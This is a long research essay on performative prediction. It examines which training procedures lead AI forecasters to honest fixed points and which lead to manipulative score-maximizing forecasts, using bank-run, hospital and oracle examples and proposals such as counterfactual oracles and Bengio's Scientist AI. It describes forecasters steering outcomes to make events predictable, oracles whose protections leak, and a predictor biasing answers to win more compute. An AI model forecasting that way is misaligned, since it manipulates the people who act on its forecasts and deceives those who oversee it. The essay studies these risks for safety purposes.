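If all five premises hold, forecasts on questions where readers react should move toward the score-maximizing ones as models grow. For the event that starts at 60% and moves 40% of the way toward the forecast, small models' forecasts would scatter around 60%, while larger models' forecasts would approach 80%. At a forecast of 80%, the event would happen only 68% of the time. The loss would fall slightly, from 0.240 to 0.232, even though the forecast would be 12 points too high. On questions where nobody reacts to the forecast, larger models would just be more accurate.

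The direction of the errors should also depend on how the audience reacts, as it does in Chan's two models. Errors from ordinary overconfidence would not reverse direction when the audience's reaction changed.

Because the trend might begin only once models can represent their readers, flat results from small models would count only weakly against the argument.

The effect of training depends on where the disposition to manipulate comes from. If it comes from optimization, the trend should appear in on-policy training under a learning rule that credits the forecaster for its influence, and should be weak or absent after fixed-data training. If general reasoning is enough to produce it, large models should begin to exploit their readers even after fixed-data training. If added capability brings the ability to manipulate without the disposition, larger models will get better at working out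 which forecast would score best but will still report their honest estimates.

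## Which forecasts each training procedure settles on

The argument that capability closes the gap assumes that training rewards influence on outcomes. Ordinary gradient training usually doesn't, even when people act on the forecasts before the outcome occurs, because of how the training program computes each small adjustment.

### Two gradients

Suppose the newspaper's forecast of a bank run is a single number p that training adjusts directly, and that it starts at 50%. After depositors read the forecast, the true chance of a run is 47.6%, as given by the bank-run function f. A month later, the training program records the outcome y as 1 if there was a run and 0 if there wasn't. The gradient of the Brier loss is 2(p − y), so a step against the gradient moves p toward y. If each step moves p 2% of the way to y, a run raises the forecast to 51% and a month without one lowers it to 49%. On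 average, the forecast moves 2% of the way from 50% to 47.6%, a fall of about 0.05 percentage points.

This calculation treats the outcome y as a constant. The forecast of 50% may have helped to cause the run, but the gradient measures only how the loss would change if the forecast were slightly different and the outcome stayed the same. Training therefore doesn't reward the learner for making a run more or less likely.

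Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, compare two expressions that look almost alike. One is the expected gradient of the score, which averages the gradient over the outcomes that the forecast p produces:

E[∂S(p, y)/∂p] = G″(p)(f(p) − p).

The other is the gradient of the expected score. It averages the score over outcomes before differentiating, so it includes the effect of changing p on the outcomes. It equals the same expression plus G′(p)f′(p), the gain from influence.

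We call the shorter expression the fixed-outcome gradient and the longer one the full gradient. If G″ is positive, the fixed-outcome gradient is zero only where f(p) = p, so a learner that follows it can stop only at a fixed point, or at 0% or 100%, where the forecast can go no further. The full gradient is usually not zero at a fixed point, so a learner that follows it does not stop there.

The name "stop-gradient" comes from a command in machine-learning software that passes a number on unchanged but makes the program treat it as a constant when it differentiates. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has this effect without the command, because a 0 or 1 in a data file has no computational link back to the forecast. This is also true in a neural network, where the training program multiplies 2(p − y) by the rate at which each parameter changes the forecast and still treats y as a constant.

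### The bank forecast under each rule

In repeated retraining, developers collect the outcomes that followed the current model's forecasts, fit a new model to them as well as they can, publish its forecasts and start again. With a proper scoring rule and plenty of data, each new forecast equals the probability that the previous one produced. For the bank, if the first forecast is 50%, the next four are 47.6%, 44.6%, 41.0% and 36.7%. The forecast is 11.6% after ten rounds of retraining and 10.3% after twelve. It approaches 10% but never goes below it.

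Small steps along the full gradient start out the same way. At 50% the influence term is zero, because a 50% forecast gets the same quadratic score whether or not a run happens. At 30% the fixed-outcome gradient is −0.216 and the full gradient is −1.016. At 10%, the accurate forecast, the fixed-outcome gradient is zero but the full gradient is still −0.64, so the learner continues past it and stops at about 3.1%, where the true chance of a run is 8.2%.

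A search over all possible forecasts would choose 100%. A search that starts at 50% and moves in small steps can't reach 100%, because the forecasts in between score worse, with the lowest score at about 52%. Small-step searches from other starting points give other results.

| Procedure | Start at 50% | Start at 55% | Start at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining, or small steps along the fixed-outcome gradient | 10% | 10% | 90% |
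| Small steps along the full gradient | 3.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Search over all forecasts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

From 55%, one kind of small step lowers the forecast and the other raises it. The true chance of a run is slightly below 55%, so a lower forecast would be more accurate. But a higher forecast makes a run more likely, and above 50% that also makes the outcome more predictable, which outweighs the small loss of accuracy.

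Treutlein and Hudson prefer the fixed-outcome rule for two reasons. Its forecasts are accurate when training settles, and which fixed point it reaches depends on where training started and on details of the procedure, not on a goal the system is serving. The second advantage can be limited. In the bank example, a forecaster that happened to start at 65% would end at 90%, and the bank would probably fail even though nothing in the training favoured failure. Treutlein and Hudson accept that searching for a fixed point can itself have bad consequences, and they think the safest oracles would predict only what they can't influence.

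### When retraining settles

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining it on that data gives the same model. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model from any start if the data respond weakly enough to the model, with a sensitivity below γ/β. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some positive amount γ everywhere, and its gradient must change at a rate of at most β. For a freely adjustable probability and the Brier loss, γ/β is 1, so retraining converges if the slope of f stays between −1 and 1.

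The bank example violates this condition because f has a slope of 1.225 at 60%. Retraining magnifies any small departure from 60%, so the forecast moves away and does not return. Near 10% the slope is 0.4, so each round of retraining leaves only 40% of the remaining distance, and near 90% each round leaves 64%. The forecast is therefore stable at both of these points, although the theorem's guarantee of a single stable point does not apply.

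Retraining can also fail when forecasts are strongly self-defeating. Suppose 30% is an accurate forecast of a patient's risk of returning to hospital, but each extra point in the forecast prompts enough follow-up care to lower the risk by two points. A forecast of 31% makes the true risk 28%. The retrained model then forecasts 28%, which raises the risk to 34%, and the next model's forecast of 34% lowers it to 22%, so the distance from 30% doubles each time. Small gradient steps would settle at 30%, because a forecast of 31% would move only slightly toward 28% before the hospital reacted to the new figure.

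Real systems usually learn from sampled outcomes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that such models converge to stable points, whether developers redeploy them after every sampled outcome or update them many times between deployments. In their experiments, frequent redeployment generally worked better than infrequent redeployment when the model's influence on outcomes was weak, and worse when it was strong.

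These guarantees don't cover large neural networks, whose loss is not strongly convex in their parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that ordinary convexity isn't enough. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a convex loss in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly predictions influence outcomes. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying where a network's forecasts could settle than for predicting whether they will.

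More recently, Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extended the guarantees to strong influence. Hardt assumes that part of every outcome doesn't depend on the model. For example, a platform may predict a video's watch time, which depends partly on the video's quality. Suppose quality alone would give a video 10 minutes, and each predicted minute adds another 1.5 because the platform promotes the video more. Plain retraining from a forecast of zero gives 10 minutes, then 25, then 47.5, and the forecast keeps growing. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge. With a penalty weight of 2, this video's forecast settles at 6.7 minutes.

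People would then watch the video for 20 minutes, three times as long as predicted. The forecasts still rank videos by quality, which is the signal Hardt wants to recover, and two rounds of retraining are enough to work out the strength of the feedback and correct for it. But retraining can converge to a forecast that isn't honest. Oesterheld and colleagues object to such penalties for forecasters because a penalized score is no longer proper, even on questions where nobody reacts to the forecast.

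Another result covers learners whose forecasts never settle. Regret is the difference between a learner's score and the score a comparison forecaster would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the learner with an adviser who knows the true probability once each forecast is public, and they score the adviser on the outcomes that the learner's own forecasts produced. Under some continuity and boundedness assumptions, the learner's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average prediction error does, even if it keeps moving among several fixed points. The average regret of a forecaster that always announced 100% for the bank would not go to zero, because the true probability would be 94.6%. Jagadeesan and colleagues instead score each alternative forecast on the outcomes it would have produced if published. By that definition, only learners that approach the score-maximizing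 forecast have vanishing regret.

### Learning rules that credit influence

Some common training methods do follow the full gradient. A policy-gradient method, which is standard in reinforcement learning, has the forecaster draw its forecast at random from a range and then makes the forecasts that scored well more likely. Suppose the forecaster has reached 10% for the bank and sometimes tries 9% and sometimes 11%. If the chance of a run stayed at 10%, both would have an expected Brier loss of 0.0901. But announcing 9% lowers the chance of a run to 9.6%, for a loss of 0.0870, and announcing 11% raises it to 10.4%, for a loss of 0.0934. The method therefore shifts toward 9% and eventually toward 3.1%. It doesn't need a formula for how depositors react, but it does need enough exploration, because the losses vary so much by chance that telling these two forecasts apart at two standard errors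 would take about 11,000 announcements of each.

Q-learning, another reinforcement learning method, estimates the average score that follows each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the newspaper tried every multiple of 10% often enough, it would settle on 100%, which has the lowest average loss, 0.054. The next best forecast is 0%, at 0.081. Because Q-learning compares forecasts across the whole range, it can find a better one far from its starting point.

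A selection process outside ordinary training can also favor forecasters that influence outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of an automated search over learning algorithms that keeps whichever one accumulates the best score, which Krueger and colleagues explored in small experiments. Suppose developers train two bank forecasters with fixed-outcome gradients, and one has a setting that rounds every forecast above 80% up to 100%. Both start at 65%. The forecaster without rounding settles at 90%, with an expected loss of 0.09. The other settles at 100%, with an expected loss of only 0.054. If the developers keep the one with the lower loss, they select for influence even though the gradients never rewarded it.

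Rewarding influence does not always distort forecasts much. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a prediction market in which the event responds to a weighted average of many forecasts, and each forecaster maximizes its own score. A forecaster with a small weight has little effect on the event's probability, so its best report is close to the true probability. In the earlier example with a fixed point of 70%, a single score maximizer would announce about 77%. If the newspaper averaged the forecasts of ten equally weighted maximizers that chose independently, each would announce about 70.5%. The distortion would be larger if the ten were copies of one model and chose their forecasts together.

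The rules also give similar forecasts when the audience reacts weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss, stable models and score-maximizing models are close together when the model has little effect on the data. In the 70% example, cutting the forecast's influence to a tenth would lower the single maximizer's forecast from 77% to 70.4%.

In some cases the stable forecast is also the score-maximizing one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a forecast of travel time on a route, where predicting a slow trip sends drivers elsewhere and makes the trip faster. Suppose a dry trip takes 30 minutes, rain adds 6, and each minute the forecast goes above 30 takes half a minute off the trip. The stable forecast for a rainy day is then 34 minutes, which also maximizes the score. The forecast changes how long the trip takes but not how unpredictable it is, so a manipulative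 forecaster would gain nothing. With a yes-or-no event, changing the probability almost always changes the uncertainty as well.

### The intensive care unit

In Hudson's intensive care example, patients get extra care only if their forecast risk of death is above 70%, so the choice of training procedure affects how many die. When a model forecasts 90%, patients get the extra care and 20% of them die. A model retrained on those patients forecasts 20%, so the next patients don't get the extra care and 90% of them die. The forecasts alternate between 90% and 20% for as long as retraining continues, and on average 55% of patients die.

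With small gradient steps, the forecast makes small movements across the threshold instead of these swings. Training on the outcomes raises the forecast toward 90% when it is below 70% and lowers it toward 20% when it is above. Retraining on all past outcomes, instead of only the latest, has the same result. The forecast stays close to 70%, and about 70% of patients die because the unit withholds the extra care in about five rounds out of seven.

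*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a stability result for all such learners, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, judged on the outcomes that occurred. If developers pick at random among all the models the learner produced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have done much better on the data the mixture generates. The theorem makes no assumption about how people respond to forecasts, so it covers thresholds like this one. It does not imply that the individual forecasts are accurate, and at the hospital each one is about 20 points too low or 50 points too high.

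The score-maximizing forecast of exactly 70% never triggers the extra care, so 90% of patients die, the worst result of any procedure. Its expected Brier loss is 0.13, still lower than the 0.21 of the learner whose forecasts move back and forth across the threshold.

An observer who saw only that the forecasts were close to 70% could mistake one learner for the other, but unlike the other learner, the score maximizer never crosses the threshold. In a simpler threshold example, Farina and Perdomo show that retraining on the full record converges to the score-maximizing forecast itself. A learner can therefore reach that forecast without being rewarded for influence.

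### Learning rule and data source

Whether a learning rule can reward influence also depends on the training data. A policy-gradient learner follows the full gradient, but that gradient has no influence term if the learner trains on already resolved questions, because its forecasts can't change their outcomes.

Suppose developers take ten thousand questions that resolved last year, have the model try several forecasts for each, and reward the forecasts that score best against the recorded answer. Some developers of current language-model forecasters use a similar method. The answers are already fixed, so changing a forecast affects only its score. The function f is therefore constant on every question, so f′ is zero and the two gradients are equal.

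| Learning rule | Outcomes that the forecasts could not affect | Outcomes that followed published forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Treats outcomes as given (ordinary gradient training, repeated retraining) | The honest probability | A fixed point, if training settles; for the bank, 10% or 90% |
| Credits the forecast's effect (policy gradients, Q-learning, selection by score) | The honest probability | A score-maximizing forecast, at least locally; for the bank, 3.1% or 100% |

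The label "reinforcement learning" is therefore a poor guide to whether training rewarded manipulation. Reinforcement learning on old questions belongs in the same category as supervised learning on them.

### Training only on hidden forecasts

The practical drawback of old questions is that the world changes. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is designed to learn from new questions while keeping f constant. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), the oracle answers every question, and then, with small probability, a random event hides the answer from everyone. An automated system later checks the hidden answer against what happened and assigns the reward. Otherwise, the oracle's episode ends with zero reward, and people read the answer only afterwards.

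The oracle's answer affects its reward only when nobody sees the answer. Its best policy is therefore to give the probability the event would have if nobody saw the forecast, even if its learning rule takes into account how forecasts change outcomes. Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of a run when the newspaper prints no forecast. The oracle forecasts 20% every time. On days when the newspaper prints this figure, the true chance is 15.8%, so readers get an inaccurate forecast, but the oracle did not choose it for its effect on them.

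The title of one forum post describes the design in machine-learning terms: *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Paul Christiano proposed a similar scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers would label a random subset of the cases a system handles, choosing the subset only after the system had answered. Any case could be chosen, so the training data would resemble the cases the system meets in use.

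The protection fails if the hidden answer, or one like it, reaches the audience some other way. Suppose the newspaper asks again whenever a forecast is hidden. If only 1% of answers are hidden, it will almost certainly get one to print, and that answer will be close to the hidden one because the same model produced both. The outcome used to score the hidden forecast then depends on what the model tends to say, almost as much as if the newspaper had printed the first answer. Gradient training on such outcomes leads back to self-fulfilling forecasts, and selecting whole models by their scores again favours those that influence the outcome. A score maximizer that expected the second answer to match its hidden one could even choose the hidden answer for its effect on depositors.

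Other forecasters can cause the same problem without anyone breaking the rules. If a rival newspaper runs its own counterfactual oracle and hides forecasts on different days, depositors will usually see one oracle's forecast when the other's is hidden. Each oracle then learns from outcomes that the other has influenced, and if the two models are similar, they are in effect training on their own influence. The newspapers could prevent this by using the same random draw to hide both forecasts together, but they would then have to do without a forecast on those days.

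### What more compute changes

More training compute brings a learner closer to the target of its own procedure. The bank forecast starts at 50% and falls to 31.7% after five rounds of retraining, 11.6% after ten, and 10% after a thousand. Its distance from 3.1%, the nearest locally score-maximizing forecast, falls from 47 points to 7 and stays there, although someone tracking the decline might expect it to reach zero. Over the same period, its distance from 100%, the highest-scoring forecast overall, grows from 50 points to 90.

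If a forecaster trains on the outcomes of its published forecasts and its learning rule gives it credit for influencing those outcomes, more compute makes it more manipulative. Extra trials let it detect smaller effects on the audience, and a wider search can move its forecast from 3.1% to 100%. If developers keep the model with the best record on published forecasts, comparing more models makes them more likely to find one whose forecasts happen to make events easier to predict.

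## What training on past data leaves undecided

When a forecaster trains only on questions that have already resolved, the honest forecast is also the one that maximizes its expected score, so an honest reporter and a score maximizer have the same training loss. This is true even when their estimates are wrong. If both mistakenly put an old event at 60%, both report 60%, because the maximizer expects that forecast to score best.

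Rubi and Johannes analyse this problem in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. In their example, a forecast that A has an 80% chance makes that the true chance, and so does a forecast of 30%. Suppose A is a certain scientist finding a research partner. A forecast of 50% or more leads potential partners to get in touch, and the chance becomes 80%. A lower forecast makes them suspect a hidden flaw, and the chance becomes 30%. The expected Brier loss is 0.16 for a forecast of 80% and 0.21 for a forecast of 30%, so a score maximizer announces 80%. An honest reporter has no preference between the two, so its choice depends on something else, such as which one its calculation reaches first.

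Training on old data does penalize a score maximizer that mistakes old questions for live ones. For an event with a 60% chance, a maximizer that expected the chance to move 40% of the way toward its forecast would announce 80%. If the event was settled before the forecast, this would add 0.04 to the expected loss, and training would correct it. The correction could produce an honest reporter or a maximizer that recognizes when nobody can react to its forecast. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that asking only about the past prevents manipulation only if the model knows that it is not itself in that past. More capable models are probably better at recognizing old questions, so this penalty is weakest for the models that are most able to manipulate outcomes.

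### Other policies that fit the same data

Factual and counterfactual forecasters can also both fit the same past data. A factual forecaster predicts what will happen, including any effects of its forecast. A counterfactual forecaster, like Armstrong's oracle, predicts what would happen if its forecast had no influence. If the scientist would have a 45% chance with no published forecast, the counterfactual forecaster announces 45%, which lowers the true chance to 30%.

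A counterfactual forecaster isn't necessarily consequence-blind. Rubi and Johannes compare it to a person who, when asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight, may choose an answer to impress friends. A factual forecaster is consequence-blind if it accurately models the machine it runs on but doesn't connect that machine with the answer it is computing. It might assume that readers will see some routine forecast, such as 40%, rather than that answer.

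| Policy | Old event with a 60% chance | Whether the scientist finds a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 60% | 30% or 80%, with no preference |
| Score maximizer | 60% | 80% |
| Counterfactual forecaster | 60% | 45% |
| Consequence-blind forecaster that assumes readers see 40% | 60% | 30% |

Forecasters can also differ in whether they optimize one forecast at a time, as myopic forecasters do, or many together. A forecaster that minimizes its total error over all future questions would benefit from fewer or easier questions, so it might announce a bank's failure partly because nobody would ask about that bank again. In past data the list of questions is fixed, so this policy has the same loss as a myopic one. Rubi and Johannes think training may well produce myopic forecasters by default, but they know of no way to check.

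Finally, a causal forecaster considers only the effects of its own answer, while an acausal one also considers what its answer implies about the answers of similar models. Suppose 10,000 depositors each ask a separate copy of the same model about the bank. Each copy's answer influences only one depositor, so a causal maximizer has almost nothing to gain by exaggerating. But the copies will all give much the same answer, so an acausal maximizer would choose as if it were choosing for all 10,000.

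A fully consequence-blind forecaster would ignore both kinds of influence. Rubi and Johannes doubt that training will produce one by default. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether realistic training would favour one, partly because a forecast can influence events in many ways, including through other AI systems that anticipate it.

### Why honesty might be simpler

These policies have the same training loss, so the result depends on inductive bias, a training method's tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data equally well. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honesty. Both an honest reporter and a score maximizer must estimate probabilities, but the maximizer must also calculate what to report. On old questions that calculation always returns the original estimate, so it adds complexity without improving the score. Bengio and colleagues go further, arguing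 formally that dangerous predictors are rare under their own design.

The simplicity argument can be made more exact using a formula from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They model a neural network as choosing the solution that minimizes

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the solution, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average cost of its errors, in bits per example. A more complicated solution wins only if its better predictions, added up over all the examples, make up for its longer description.

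They tested the formula on networks that classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. In the first version, the digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. In the second, a watermark was more reliable than the shape, but using it meant memorizing many patterns. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched from colour to shape in the first version and from shape to watermark in the second. Across many variations, the amounts of data at which they switched correlated at 0.976 with the formula's predictions.

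On old questions, D is the same for an honest reporter and a score maximizer. If the maximizer takes 50 more bits to describe, its total is 50 bits higher however many questions there are. So the formula favours honesty by a constant margin, if honesty is simpler. Marty and colleagues did not test this case, because their competing solutions always differed in accuracy. The real difference in complexity is also unknown. They estimate L from how quickly a network learns a solution, and for a score maximizer that would require training data on which it behaves differently from an honest reporter.

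The simplicity argument gives weaker support to an honest forecaster that stays accurate when readers react. This forecaster has to search for a forecast that stays true once published to arrive at 30% or 80% for the scientist, and that search doesn't improve its score on old questions either. Simplicity most clearly favours a forecaster that never considers the effect of its own announcement. Such a forecaster would not manipulate, but it might often be wrong when readers react.

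### Why search might be simpler

A preference for simplicity in training might instead produce a forecaster that searches for high-scoring answers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. In the paper's example, a list of every turn in a long maze would take a long description, but a program that can solve any maze may be quite short. A training method biased toward short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver even when trained on only one maze.

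Varied tasks also favour search. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model in which training has a total amount P of optimization to spend on N kinds of situation. It can spend some of this, c(x), on building a search procedure that contributes x in every situation. Each situation then gets

(P − c(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a search procedure uses 200 of it but adds 5 to each kind of situation. With 10 kinds, each gets 85 with the procedure and 100 without it, so the procedure isn't worth building. With 1,000 kinds, each gets 5.8 with it and only 1 without it.

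Predicting human behaviour may also encourage learned search, because people search for ways to reach their goals, and a network that models this could reuse the same mechanism. A penalty on computing time would discourage it. Learned search seems fairly likely in general forecasting, because the questions are very varied and many are about people. If a model already has a general procedure for finding answers that meet a goal, making it maximize its score might add very little to its description. Making it report honestly could add more, if that required a separate rule against using the procedure on its own forecasts.

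Networks can learn to search without a built-in planner. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The network stored planned moves in particular parts of its memory, extended these plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and cut off paths that ran into obstacles. Erasing what 59 plan-storing channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Four other networks, trained separately, had similar mechanisms.

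But planning helps a network solve Sokoban puzzles during training, whereas searching for an influential forecast never helps on old questions, because their outcomes are already settled. A forecaster might learn to search for the best explanation of the evidence, or to work out what a politician would do next, without ever searching among the forecasts it could announce.

A learned search may also have an objective other than the training score. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for red things, and would then go to the wrong place if the doors were blue. Similarly, a forecaster might learn to search for answers that resemble expert opinion rather than answers that maximize its score.

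### Does training make the score a goal?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't in general produce agents whose main goal is reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can, the reward strengthens the robot's computations for recognizing and picking up trash. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, its training has given it no reason to press it. Turner makes a similar point about training losses.

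For a forecaster trained on old questions, this implies that training strengthens the computations that estimate probabilities. Attempts to influence events never lowered the loss, so training never strengthened them. However, a model might have found its training answers by working out which number would score best. Training would strengthen that method too, because it works equally well on old questions. Turner has since acknowledged that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training may well strengthen reasoning about reward.

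Turner's essay is about policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated score, is a plausible example.

I think Turner is right that selecting a model for low loss doesn't by itself make low loss the model's goal. But the argument doesn't rule out such a goal, and experiments on score-seeking are better evidence of how often it arises.

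### Simplicity in larger models

If the preference for simple solutions changes with scale, the balance between these arguments may change too. Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) cites evidence that larger models have a stronger preference for simplicity. After training, they can have fewer effective parameters (roughly, parameters whose values the data determine) than smaller models, and larger language models generate sequences that a shorter program could produce. Wilson describes the reason as an open question.

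It is also unclear what kind of simplicity networks prefer. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) leaves open whether the preference extends to all short programs, as the maze argument requires. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes a strong skew toward simple functions in common network designs, but disputes the explanation that solutions that generalize well take up more of the space of possible parameter settings.

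Developers can also change the preference for simple solutions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and Jiang (2025) attribute it to a common choice of activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. They trained replacement functions that favoured more complex solutions and improved performance on several kinds of task, including prediction from tables of data.

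Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a solution. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor has a simplicity bias relative to some description language. Pretraining can change what counts as simple, and Marty and colleagues suggest that it makes complex solutions easier to learn. A small model might need 50 extra bits to become a score maximizer, while a large one that already has a general search procedure and a representation of its readers might need only 5. The large model could have a stronger bias toward simplicity, but honest reporting would have a smaller simplicity advantage. None of these studies compared honest reporters with score maximizers, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

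### Why more data may not help

More past questions and more compute can improve a forecaster's estimates, but they provide no evidence about what it should do when its forecast affects the outcome. Compute may still change which policy the forecaster learns, through inductive bias.

Old records often reflect the influence of other forecasters, such as analysts or earlier AI models. A model could sometimes learn from these records how people react to forecasts. But Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that the effect of predictions cannot in general be identified if the earlier forecaster always made the same prediction from the same facts.

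Suppose a lender's model raised an applicant's risk score by two points for every extra $1,000 of debt, and the records show the chance of default rising by three percentage points. The debt might cause the whole increase directly. Or it might cause one percentage point directly, while each point of risk score adds another by raising the interest rate. Both explanations fit the records, however many there are, but they imply different default rates under a new scoring model. Random variation in the risk scores would show which explanation is right, if the lender had recorded the scores.

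Even full knowledge of how people react wouldn't settle the forecaster's policy, since an honest reporter and a score maximizer could both use it.

Training on outcomes that the model itself influenced can favour either the honest policy or the manipulative one, depending on the learning rule. For the newspaper's bank, starting from a forecast of 50%, ordinary gradient training settles at an accurate 10%, while a policy-gradient method settles at a manipulative 3.1%. The two policies must also differ on the training examples. In the scientist's case, a model that settles on 80% could be following either one.

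Training data can also reflect the influence of an earlier model's forecasts. Suppose a score maximizer announced a 100% chance of failure for many banks like the one in the newspaper example, and 94.6% of them failed. An honest model trained on those outcomes would announce 94.6% for the next such bank, which would make its true chance of failure 92.6%. With further retraining, the forecasts would approach 90%. They would then be accurate and show no sign of the maximizer's influence, but most of the banks would still fail.

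### Choosing a fixed point and landing on one

A self-fulfilling forecast can do serious harm even if the forecaster did not choose it for its effects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital reserves the treatment for the patients a model predicts will live longest. But these patients tend to have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

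Suppose 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months whether or not they are treated. Of patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive that long with treatment and 20% without it. A model trained when everyone was treated would forecast 60% and 40%. If the hospital then treats only patients whose forecast is above 50%, survival among those with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%. The model now separates the two groups better, so it would do well on a common check. A retrained model would correctly forecast 20% for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would continue to withhold a treatment that doubles their chance of survival.

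A more honest forecaster would not help these patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that such a model should be judged by how its use changes treatment and outcomes, not by its accuracy.

When a forecaster chooses among fixed points by their scores, its influence consistently favours predictable outcomes. Suppose each of 1,000 small firms has the scientist's two fixed points, 30% and 80%, for its probability of bankruptcy. If a forecaster landed on each equally often, about 550 firms would go bankrupt. If it maximized its score, it would announce 80% every time, and about 800 would. Rubi and Johannes suggest that it could be safer for this reason if forecasters didn't choose their fixed points, though they still worry about not knowing which one a forecaster will reach.

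A forecaster that started with a high estimate for every firm might also arrive at 80% each time, with just as many bankruptcies. The two forecasters would behave differently if readers' reactions changed so that the lower fixed point was 10% instead of 30%. The score maximizer would switch to 10%, because the expected Brier loss would be 0.09 there and 0.16 at 80%. The other forecaster would still arrive at 80%.

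## A formal argument that manipulative predictors are rare

Past data cannot show which of several equally accurate policies a forecaster has learned. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues try to settle this through the forecaster's design, and theirs is the most developed case against convergence on manipulation. Their design, the Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded, and builds on a 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Its core is a predictor that gives probabilities for statements in natural language.

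### The honest target

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset. Before training, developers rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote those words on a certain date. Only measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as facts. To explain why someone made a claim, the predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true. Users can then ask for this estimate instead of an imitation of what people say.

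The design treats a published forecast as an intervention. In the bank example, the predictor estimates the chance of a bank run for each figure the newspaper might print. The right answer is 10% if the newspaper prints 10%, 47.6% if it prints 50%, and 94.6% if it prints 100%. Each question has one right answer, so the predictor has no fixed point to choose. Separate code, called the scaffold, decides what to publish.

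False answers to these questions could still steer events. If the predictor wrongly predicted that printing 10% would raise the chance of a run to 30%, the scaffold would reject 10% as inconsistent and might print 90% instead. Nobody would discover the error, because the 10% forecast would never have been tested.

Bengio and colleagues exclude score maximizers by requiring that only the posterior minimize the training objective across every question the predictor can answer. A score maximizer and an honest reporter have the same loss on resolved questions, but the objective also covers questions about live forecasts, where they differ.

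Much of the argument depends on that requirement, and it is unclear how developers would meet it. No dataset records what depositors would have done after a forecast that nobody published, and nobody can compute the exact posterior, so the objective must rely partly on consistency. For example, the mechanism that explains how depositors reacted to past rumours must also explain how they would react to a forecast. Developers could also add toy cases in which a prediction changed the outcome. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes getting accurate answers to such what-if questions as an open problem.

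The claim that more compute brings the predictor closer to honest answers is also partly an assumption. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, the predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask it. From this they prove that the predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior is uncertain. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor.

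### Keeping consequences out of training

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. A predictor would learn this behaviour only if something in training favoured it. The Scientist AI design therefore requires consequence-invariance, meaning that no training signal may depend on the effects of the answers the predictor gives once deployed. This rule covers the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the model.

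The rule also forbids rewarding a predictor in training for effects it only anticipates. Developers could train a predictor entirely on old data and still reward it for how accurate it expected to be after release. Bengio (2025) warned in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a predictor might bias its answers to persuade engineers to give it more computing power. The predictor may forecast the effects of its answers, as long as training doesn't reward it for causing them.

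Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance as a symmetry. If two futures are interchangeable under the prior, training must not favour predictors that lead to one over predictors that lead to the other. In their example, a point moves one step right or left along a line. Any published forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right is self-fulfilling, because the chance of that step equals the forecast. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry and forecasts 60% at position 5 must forecast 40% at position −5. It can't drive the point toward +10 from both places, because that would take forecasts above 50% at both. A predictor that respects the symmetry can still drive the point toward zero.

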